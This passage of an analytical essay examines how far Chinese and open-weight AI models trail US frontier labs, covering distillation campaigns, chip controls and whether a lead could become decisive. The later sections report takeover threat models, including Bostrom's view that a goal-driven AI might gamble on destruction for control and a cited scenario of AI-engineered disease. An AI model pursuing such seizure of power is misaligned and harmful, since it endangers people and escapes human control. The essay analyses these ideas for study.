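DeepSeek had an interest in choosing benchmarks on which its model did well. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to check that it was running the model properly.

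Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, is a more extreme example, and its results can be cited both for and against the claim that China has caught up. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had all but erased the American lead, citing a ranking of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of software that users see. On Cloutier and colleagues' composite, it may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, though they still prefer Fable for their daily work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that commentators keep describing China as catching up although evaluations have consistently placed its models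 months behind.

Followers may also tune their models to public tests, whose questions anyone can study. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, researchers measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model reached each score, in steps of about five percentage points. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI draws the same contrast and suggests that developers of open-weight models work harder at raising their scores on public tests. It therefore warns that its own estimate of a four-month gap is probably too low.

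The private result may overstate the gap, however. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and this can lower the models' performance without anyone noticing. Testers also try more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a step early with a lucky score. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that counts as private, and this could have raised its closed models' scores. AISI's results may also overstate the gap, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

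Some of the studies divide models by country and others by licence. The choice has made little difference since about mid-2024, because Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models. Before that, Meta published the strongest ones, and Chinese models were notably further behind. The lags of Chinese models and open-weight models could diverge again. Alibaba offers its largest Qwen 4 model only through paid access. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was about six months behind the frontier, roughly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but its lag does not measure the position of the United States, which also has the leader.

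Any government or company with enough chips can download and run the best open-weight model, so no potential coalition member needs to trail the frontier by more than that model does in the AI it can use. It may trail by much more in the AI it can build. Other frontier companies are much closer to the leader, since the top companies overtake one another every few weeks or months.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

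All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, which often excludes the best ones. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. They estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing Claude Mythos and releasing Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. According to Epoch AI, leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

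If a leader waits four months before releasing a model and its follower releases at once, a measured lag of three months means the follower's internal models are seven months behind the leader's. If both wait four months, the measured lag is accurate. Nobody has published comparable figures on how long Chinese developers wait, so the size of the correction is unknown. The correction matters most for the research feedback loop, which runs on internal models.

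### Is the gap widening?

Raschka's release-day figures for major models show no steady trend, but the gap is narrowing on other measures. AISI's result of four to seven months on hacking is down from the six to ten months it found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Using external data, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also concluded that the general gap had narrowed over two years to four to eight months.

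Cloutier and colleagues describe a gap that halves with each era, but their evidence is thin. They have only three eras, the choice of the first model in each is a matter of judgement, and they have two figures for the gap in the latest era, 4.8 and 6 months. If the gap is 6 months, it has fallen from 8.5 months by closer to a third than a half. They also measure how long followers take to match the model that opened an era, and the frontier keeps moving during that time.

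The evidence that the gap is widening is no stronger. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second an average over five months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since on both public and private tests. The agreement between these two unrelated sets of tests is the best evidence that the trend is real, although the researchers relied on an AI model for many of their decisions about which results to count.

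Late in 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if restrictions on chips and distillation tighten. Months earlier, its article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* had reported an estimate of about four months from the software organisation Mozilla. The later article's other evidence is weaker than it looks. It presents Epoch AI's result on hacking as a gap in general intelligence, and its comparison of 65 points with 47 comes from an index to which Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The report that Zhipu AI has delayed releases for lack of chips could be an early sign of real widening, because a follower that releases less often is further behind on average. Raschka's index, which keeps the same scale over time, had Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind in December.

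### What a steady lag implies

The best ECI score rose by 33 points from March 2023 to April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate 4.5 points to a doubling of training compute, so this gain corresponds to about 170 times as much compute. Open-weight models trailed the frontier by three or four months on average over the same period.

Such a small change in the followers' lag is hard to reconcile with a leader that is already pulling away. In the example where a leader grows tenfold in two years and its followers fivefold, the lag grows by about seven months every two years. Epoch AI's average lag rose by one month between two periods whose midpoints are 21 months apart. Both averages are rounded, so the true increase could be anywhere from about zero to about two months. If it is one month, followers have advanced about 5 per cent more slowly than the frontier, and at that rate their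 lag would take more than a decade to grow from four months to ten. But followers have learned from the leaders' models and used American chips, and they may not keep getting that help.

A steady lag is compatible with increasing returns, because a leader and follower that grow by the same law stay a constant time apart. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's would rise only once progress sped up, and the ECI has climbed at a fairly steady rate since 2024. The record so far therefore can't distinguish ordinary exponential growth from the early part of a hyperbolic curve.

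The ratio implied by a four-month lag depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The table below assumes that the relation between ECI points and compute still holds, which is doubtful for the last row.

| Speed of the frontier | Points gained in four months | Equivalent ratio in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, 14 points a year | 4.7 | 2 times |
| Twice as fast | 9.3 | 4 times |
| Four times as fast | 18.7 | 18 times |
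| Ten times as fast | 46.7 | 1,300 times |

If the frontier moved ten times as fast, followers would have to cut their lag from four months to twelve days to keep the ratio at 2.

Releases have already sped up. Cloutier and colleagues find that the leading companies released a model every 120 days in the era of reasoning models and every 51 days in the era of agents. The earlier time to parity of 8.5 months covered about two frontier releases, and the more recent 4.8 to 6 months covered about three. Measured in releases, followers have fallen further behind, even though the gap in months has shrunk. But more frequent releases may be smaller improvements, and the steady rise of the ECI suggests that many are.

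Hacking offers a better test, because capability there did jump. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest gains ever, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its lag estimate of four to seven months did not show whether open-weight models would match those gains. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is at the upper end of that range. The two groups used different tests, but the lag does not seem to have grown much.

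The models differed greatly in what they could do at a given moment. In the summer tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the best closed models turned a software flaw into full control of the program in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The best closed models completed The Last Ones in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3 in one. Defenders who planned around the lag in months would have correctly judged how long they had, but an attacker with the leader's model could already do things that no follower's model could.

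## How capabilities leak from the leader, and whether leaks can be stopped

Followers with a fraction of the leaders' computing power have stayed within months of the frontier, so they must be getting much of what the leaders learn. Some of it reaches them because a leader publishes a method, sells access to a model or allows the sale of chips. A leader can stop doing these things, but it would lose the income and influence they bring. Other knowledge escapes without the leader's consent because staff leave, people steal it, and results are cheaper to reproduce once somebody has obtained them.

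### What leaders publish

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company hid the reasoning from users but published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Forethought believes this announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, because rivals now knew that the approach worked and roughly how performance improved with more computing power. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview 4.3 months later, and DeepSeek published R1's weights and training methods, which American developers could use as freely as anyone else.

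People still disagree about how much R1 owed to OpenAI's announcement and how much to the outputs of OpenAI's models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeat the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers for the journal *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its base model had trained on web pages that may contain AI-generated text.

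The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and its sister model V3, but GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3, in which case much of the list is irrelevant to the original R1.

### Distillation

Laboratories routinely distil their own models, training smaller and cheaper versions on the larger ones' answers. Distillation is disputed when a competitor does it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

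By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily averages.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
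| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

In its analysis of the February accusations, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (pieces of text) per exchange. On that assumption, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A comparable training set for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But the number of tokens is only a rough measure of the benefit. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse when trained on a teacher model's outputs, and that the gains are largest for skills in which a laboratory has no training process of its own.

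80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models and helps about as much as having four times as many chips. These two figures are roughly consistent. By Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a fourfold increase in training compute adds nine ECI points, or almost eight months of progress at the present pace, and half of the 13-month gap that computing power alone would imply is six and a half months. However, that half also includes whatever Chinese laboratories gained from published methods and their own ideas, so distillation's share is probably smaller. Interconnects doubted in February that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories, but at that time Anthropic had reported only 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, about one eightieth of what it later counted in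 two weeks of July.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and no outsider has published a check of its logs. The accused companies have said little in public. *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Two months later OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of a campaign against its models. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's allegations, and Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese laboratories reject the view that distillation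 explains their progress.

The American agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, so such data could have shaped only the last stage of training. Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt to distill Fable, a failed one by Zhipu.

Chinese sources confirm that distillation is widespread. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents. They show researchers and companies using American models to prepare training material for smaller ones, with encouragement from Beijing. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual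 property theft.

### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

American companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China since October 2022. 80,000 Hours describes three ways around the restriction. Chinese firms have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just under the rules' limits. They can also buy the powerful H200 chip, which the United States approved for sale in January. But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. Smugglers have also moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips.

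The third and largest channel is renting chips abroad. The restrictions on chip sales did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips in foreign data centres. Tencent rents them from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried 15 hard drives in a suitcase. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

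American companies and their customers earned money from the purchases and rentals, and only the smuggling required deception. The leader's government can therefore see most of the trade and stop it with a rule.

### Staff, theft and the falling cost of repetition

Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge of what their last lab tried and what failed. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. No one has estimated how many months of progress this transfer of knowledge is worth.

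The best-documented theft also involved an employee. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China, and a jury later convicted him. Such files help a rival build computing infrastructure. Stealing a model's weights would matter more, because the rival could immediately run the model on chips it already had, as with an open-weight release.

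A follower can also wait, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year and the follower already knows that the result is possible. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms for initial training cut the compute needed about threefold a year. In December 2025 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model might fall 60-fold a year. Scher's figure also includes other things developers have learned since that model was built, such as better data, better training after the initial stage, and distillation.

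The table applies both rates to a follower with one sixteenth of the leader's compute, which is roughly China's position relative to the United States. It also applies the tenfold rate that Cunningham and colleagues list for the whole development process.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed to repeat a result six months later | Time until a follower with one sixteenth of the compute can repeat it |
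|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 58 per cent | 30 months |
| 10-fold | 32 per cent | 14 months |
| 60-fold | 13 per cent | 8 months |

Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, which fits the highest rate best. But the sixteenfold difference is between whole countries, and one Chinese laboratory may use nearly as much compute on its best model as an American one does. In that case, a lower rate would also explain the lag.

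### Why imitation tends to end at parity

A follower can copy only what the leader has already done, so copying adds nothing once the two are level. After that, the follower moves ahead only if its own research is faster. A follower that catches up may also not stay level. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, because four American companies had released new models.

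The latest training methods make copying even less sufficient. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. According to Interconnects, most of the compute goes into generating these attempts, which must come from the model being trained, not a stronger one. A follower that has copied a leader's answers must still supply the compute for this stage itself.

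A follower can still overtake the leader, because a student model can surpass its teacher. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than the larger Opus, partly because the company had distilled it so well from versions of Opus. A follower can also learn from several leaders at once, and the American agencies say that Chinese laboratories have tried to take the best capabilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If each leader is ahead in a different skill, a model that copied all of them well could beat any one of them overall, though no published comparison shows that this has happened.

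The third way is to use the leader's model for research, as in Whitfill's example of the company that builds GPT-9 with help from GPT-8. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude for research on model design and to build its training environments, and that Zhipu used it to filter training data. This help doesn't shrink as the gap closes. Anthropic has tried to withhold it by technical means. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the company's June announcement that Fable 5 would become less effective, without notice to the user, when used to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of its traffic. Limiting so little traffic costs almost nothing in sales, but Anthropic has to recognise the customers, and the distillers had hidden their identities.

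### Attempts to close the channels

The United States tightened its control of rented chips on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or another restricted country access to more than a set amount of computing power (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later begins to serve such a company. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). If the servers in the suitcase case held eight such chips each, which is usual, the engineers were using about three times the limit.

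The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. American authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes the company as saying its business is lawful.

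The evidence so far suggests controls work when governments enforce them. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Within weeks of the November rule, Tom's Hardware cited reports of unused computing capacity in the region. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect will not appear before February 2027. The controls also push followers towards chips the leader does not control. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, although Huawei's next accelerator performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's newest.

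AI companies run their own defences against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic show users at most a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full record is the most useful material for training an imitator. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how the company stopped an attempt in July to extract that record. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent.

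A 90 per cent cut would still leave Alibaba with 15 million exchanges in three months, about as many as Anthropic reported for all three laboratories in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million. The measurements come from Anthropic itself, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company does not know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques.

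Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu switched from Fable to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. After Anthropic's latest changes, DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* says this claim relies on anonymous sources and that none of the three companies had confirmed it. If several companies sell models of similar quality, one badly protected model is enough for a follower to distill from.

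Some of the transcripts used for distillation come from ordinary users. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of such users' conversations with Claude from data vendors. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct attacks, and a Lawfare article is titled *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. According to Interconnects, restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation.

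The most complete protection is to withhold the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Followers can still reach the same level by other means, and 80,000 Hours reports that China is expected to have a model as good as Mythos within months.

### Secrecy once AI does the research

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's article on outgrowing the world, expects commerce to keep spreading capabilities even after AI has overtaken human researchers. AI supplies only thinking, and most of the factories, workers and raw materials that could put it to use are outside the leading country, so that country's AI companies would earn the most by selling abroad. He imagines American AI teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, which would put the new technology in Germany from the start. Banning such sales would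 cost the companies a lot of revenue and might hand their customers to Chinese competitors.

Kokotajlo argues that studying a rival's products, like leaks and spying, will not speed up as much as research. If research runs a hundred times as fast as today and foreign engineers still need months to learn how a new product works, the product will be obsolete before they finish. In his view, leaks would also become rarer. When AI systems do the research, few humans know anything worth stealing, a human spy cannot join a staff of AI systems, and he expects it to be much easier to stop those systems leaking than to silence an industry full of people. He also thinks a leader well into the acceleration would be much harder to hack.

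Davidson accepts that spying and hacking would decline, but he believes they account for only a small part of diffusion and that selling and publishing o1 mattered more. He also asks why copying should speed up less than invention, given that a copier starts with extra clues. The answer depends on whether both sides have AI of similar quality. Davidson assumed they would, while Kokotajlo assumed the leader's AI would be far better than anyone else's for at least some months. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast acceleration a six-month lead could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, and he agreed that copying might be too slow to help. At the pace of 2026, a six-month lead means about a threefold difference. He still thinks followers could catch up if the software acceleration ends and industrial growth then takes years.

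Events in 2026 support each of them on a different point. Distillation needs no human leaker, and Alibaba's 1.6 million exchanges a day show that this important channel already runs at machine speed, which weakens Kokotajlo's argument that diffusion must stay slow. But distillation depends on the leader selling access, so whether capabilities keep spreading depends largely on how much the leader would lose by stopping.

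Selling nothing would be very expensive. OpenAI's reserves of about $130 billion would cover its operating costs for roughly a year and a half without revenue, far short of the five years that Kokotajlo thought in 2019 was possible for a leading project. The company could last somewhat longer because it would save what it spends on serving customers and could use those chips for research. Protecting a model that remains on sale also costs money. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Since September it has also charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones.

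Withholding only the newest model is much cheaper. Anthropic withheld the Mythos models from the public and still reached $17 billion in quarterly revenue because its other models sold well. Kokotajlo expects a leader to do this deliberately, keeping its best system for itself and selling the second best, which would still be better than anything a rival offered.

How much business a leader loses by holding back a model depends on the size of its lead. When the best public model holds its place for about seven weeks, competitors may pass a company that waits four months to release a model. If the leader's older models were still better than everyone else's newest, customers would have nowhere better to go, and the leader could keep its best work secret without losing much business. Competition for customers therefore spreads capabilities most reliably while the race is close, and less so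 as one company pulls ahead.

A company's incentives also differ from its country's. Davidson points out that an American company with a monopoly on the best AI could profit from helping foreign firms copy products that other American companies invented. Selling this help would earn the company money but reduce the country's lead.

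## How large a lead would have to be to be decisive

A leader that kept its best AI to itself would still have to turn it into power over everyone else. It could do this by force, either by building weapons that no combination of rivals could resist or by disabling its rivals' weapons. It could also outgrow the rest of the world economically without fighting. People who write about the military route usually measure the necessary lead in years of technology, while the economic route depends on shares of world output.

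### Past technology races

Bostrom compares the length of the *takeoff*, the transition from human-level to far superhuman AI, with the lag between the leading project and the next. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project almost certainly finishes before any other begins, and is then much stronger than its competitors. If it lasts years or decades, several projects go through it together and none gets far enough ahead to dominate. For a takeoff of intermediate length, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

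To see how long lags usually are, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop for military or symbolic reasons. The slower country followed after roughly 49 months for the atomic bomb, and after 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months for the other five. Three of these lags were shorter than six months, so with a lag like those, the second country could start its own takeoff before a six-month takeoff in the first had finished. Open-weight AI models now trail the frontier by roughly three to eight months, and the top companies trail one another by less. A takeoff would therefore have to be very short for one company to complete it alone.

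Espionage and published information helped the slower country in many of these races, and the first success also proved that the goal could be reached. Bostrom doubts that this help keeps growing as the gap widens. He compares a follower to a racing cyclist who drops so far back that the riders in front no longer shelter him from the wind. A leader that far ahead may use methods that its followers cannot adopt, and it may be strong enough to stop leaks or sabotage its rivals.

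In Bostrom's illustrative model of a takeoff, an AI system doubles its capability every 18 months until it contributes as much to its own improvement as people do. After that, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system becomes a thousand times as capable within 18 months. A four-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as its follower before this speed-up and 2.2 times as capable 14 months after it begins. Three days before the model's growth becomes infinite, the leader is 44 times as capable. Physical limits would intervene before then, but a lead that looked harmless for more than a year could still become overwhelming within weeks.

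### Kokotajlo's thirty-year comparison

Kokotajlo applied the Elo scale, on which a chess player with a 400-point lead wins about nine games in ten, to war. He estimated that the Axis powers in 1941 were about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which corresponds to a 15 per cent chance of winning, and that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of around 1910. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.

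Kokotajlo's evidence comes mostly from ships and aircraft. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later types made those steamships obsolete in turn. He believes that a single ship of a new type could have beaten all the older ones together, and that fighter aircraft facing opponents 30 years older would be limited only by their supply of ammunition. He admits that he is no historian, and the ratings are his own guesses.

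Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, an essay on military competition in AI, gives a more recent example. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers in the whole conflict. This supports the claim about battles, but a large coalition was fighting one country, and it stopped well short of ruling that country afterwards. The United States had a clear technological advantage for years in Vietnam and against the Taliban and still lost, so a lead that wins every battle may not be enough to govern the people on the other side.

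Kokotajlo divides these 30 years by an assumed speed-up of 10 to 100 times and gets a necessary lead of four months to three years. The table shows this division and also the speed-up needed if the lead is six months, which is roughly how far followers trail today.

| Speed of change compared with the industrial age | Lead equivalent to 30 industrial years | Industrial-age equivalent of a six-month lead |
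|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years |
| 30 times | 1 year | 15 years |
| 60 times | 6 months | 30 years |
| 100 times | 3.6 months | 50 years |

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means three or four, that is about 30 times the old speed, and a six-month lead would equal about 15 years of progress at the old speed, half of what Kokotajlo thinks is necessary. In his scenario, the leader's advantage shrinks midway through the transition to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 industrial years. That requires change 30 to 300 times as fast, three times the speeds he started with. The conversion also assumes that everything speeds up together. Shipyards, training and troop movements may not keep pace with research, in which case the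 necessary lead would be longer than the table shows.

### A company against the world

Christiano's concession that a major power could pull ahead did not extend to companies, for reasons he gave in an earlier discussion. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, where participants considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold rise in its productivity would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

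AI companies have grown since then. Anthropic and OpenAI now spend at yearly rates of about $70 billion and $84 billion, and world output is around $120 trillion, so either would need to become about 1,500 times as productive to match the world. Christiano also thought that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant company's assets than the company was to take theirs. He made one exception, for sudden changes in what matters. If AI research quickly and unexpectedly grew from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company's share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent.

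Another participant cited the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, in which Cortés and Pizarro each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that European diseases and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. In a later comment in KatjaGrace's discussion, Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could also win through allies, by advising one human faction in a war among several. If he is right, the size of the technological lead needed depends heavily on how divided the other side is.

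### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest any state has come to a decisive lead was probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. It lasted a little over four years, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. The United States did not know in advance how long it would last. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, American officials and scientists were obsessed with predicting when it would end. A contributor to the discussion of the online essay *the abruptness of nuclear weapons* says some planners expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 20 years to build a bomb.

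One view is that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive, a two-year lead would not, and no other technology would have given so much power so quickly. On this view, the United States could at least have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, a RAND Corporation consultant from 1948, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had one.

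Several readers disagreed. They put the American arsenal at fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948, and one cited an account that it was barely a dozen, most of them unusable. Slow propeller bombers would have had to carry these bombs past jet fighters. The Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response, and much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at secret sites that the Americans could not have hit. A member of KatjaGrace's group added that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. These are forum contributors' opinions, and their figures conflict, but they all suggest that the United States had invented the weapon without yet building enough bombs, or the aircraft to deliver them.

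American factories could not mass-produce atomic bombs until after 1950, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own. A lead is useful only for the time that remains after an invention has been turned into working equipment. If the United States had needed two years to build a decisive arsenal, it would have had two years of its four-year lead left to use it. Soviet espionage shortened the lead, and Ord (2022) describes its success against the American and British programmes as dramatic.

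A contributor to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* concludes that the bomb is a poor analogy for AI, because software needs no mass production once written. That argument holds for AI systems that attack computers, and the best closed models can already do things in hacking that no open-weight model can. It is much weaker for drones, missiles or robots, which have to be manufactured. A leader with a six-month advantage would gain little from an excellent missile design if the factory took a year to build.

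*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that a small edge in one crucial skill could be enough to defeat everyone if attack is easier than defence. Its example is an AI system that spreads engineered diseases, then uses ordinary logistics and purchased drone factories to take over what remains. The attacker must be able to rebuild afterwards and must not depend on the people it harms for electricity or supplies. A company or state that depends on selling to the rest of the world would not meet the second condition.

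The United States also chose not to use its monopoly. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to be the aggressors in another war. This restraint does not settle whether the advantage was decisive under Bostrom's definition, which concerns only ability. But restraint matters a great deal to followers because it gives them time to catch up, in this case four years. Bostrom argues that human leaders avoid such gambles partly because they are risk-averse, and that an AI system with its own goals might accept a 50 per cent chance of destruction for a 50 per cent chance of control.

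### Supply chains and nuclear deterrence

A military lead built on AI depends on suppliers in other countries. Forethought's article on outgrowing the world describes a scenario in which the United States has to rediscover everything that the chipmaking-equipment maker ASML has learned before it can produce more chips. A leader under embargo would keep the chips it already had. But the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so after a year without new chips, the leader would have about 30 per cent of the computing power it would have had by keeping pace.

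Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle to the military route. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. It depends on the *second strike*, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. While a state has this ability, a rival cannot threaten its territory or government without risking destruction, however large the rival's technical lead. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has little leverage over anything Russia's leaders care about enough.

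To remove a rival's second strike, the leader would have to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that could stop its retaliation. AI could help with each. It might find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. But the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without detecting each other.

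One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment. Suppose a rival has ten at sea, and AI gives the attacker an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each. The chance of finding all ten is then about 60 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of finding all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance for each. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so a leader would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an untested estimate.

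The defender's countermeasures can also be much cheaper than the attacker's technology. A state can hang netting over roads, build decoys, play recordings of submarines underwater or drive its missile launchers faster. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think a cyberattack on launch networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because even a bunker 700 metres underground needs a connection to its weapons. But the attacker could not test the malware against the real system.

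Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the outcome depends on whether AI progress produces military advantage faster than other states adapt. Rivals would see a leader covering the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and would have time to respond. They might not notice if the leader only got much better at analysing its existing satellite images and intercepted signals, and could then be vulnerable for a short period without knowing it. He expects technical limits and slow institutions to remain even in a very fast takeoff, since armed forces need time to test a new system and change their plans.

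Deterrence protects only states that have nuclear weapons, and it protects their survival more than their influence. A nuclear power could be safe from invasion while its share of the world economy fell to almost nothing.
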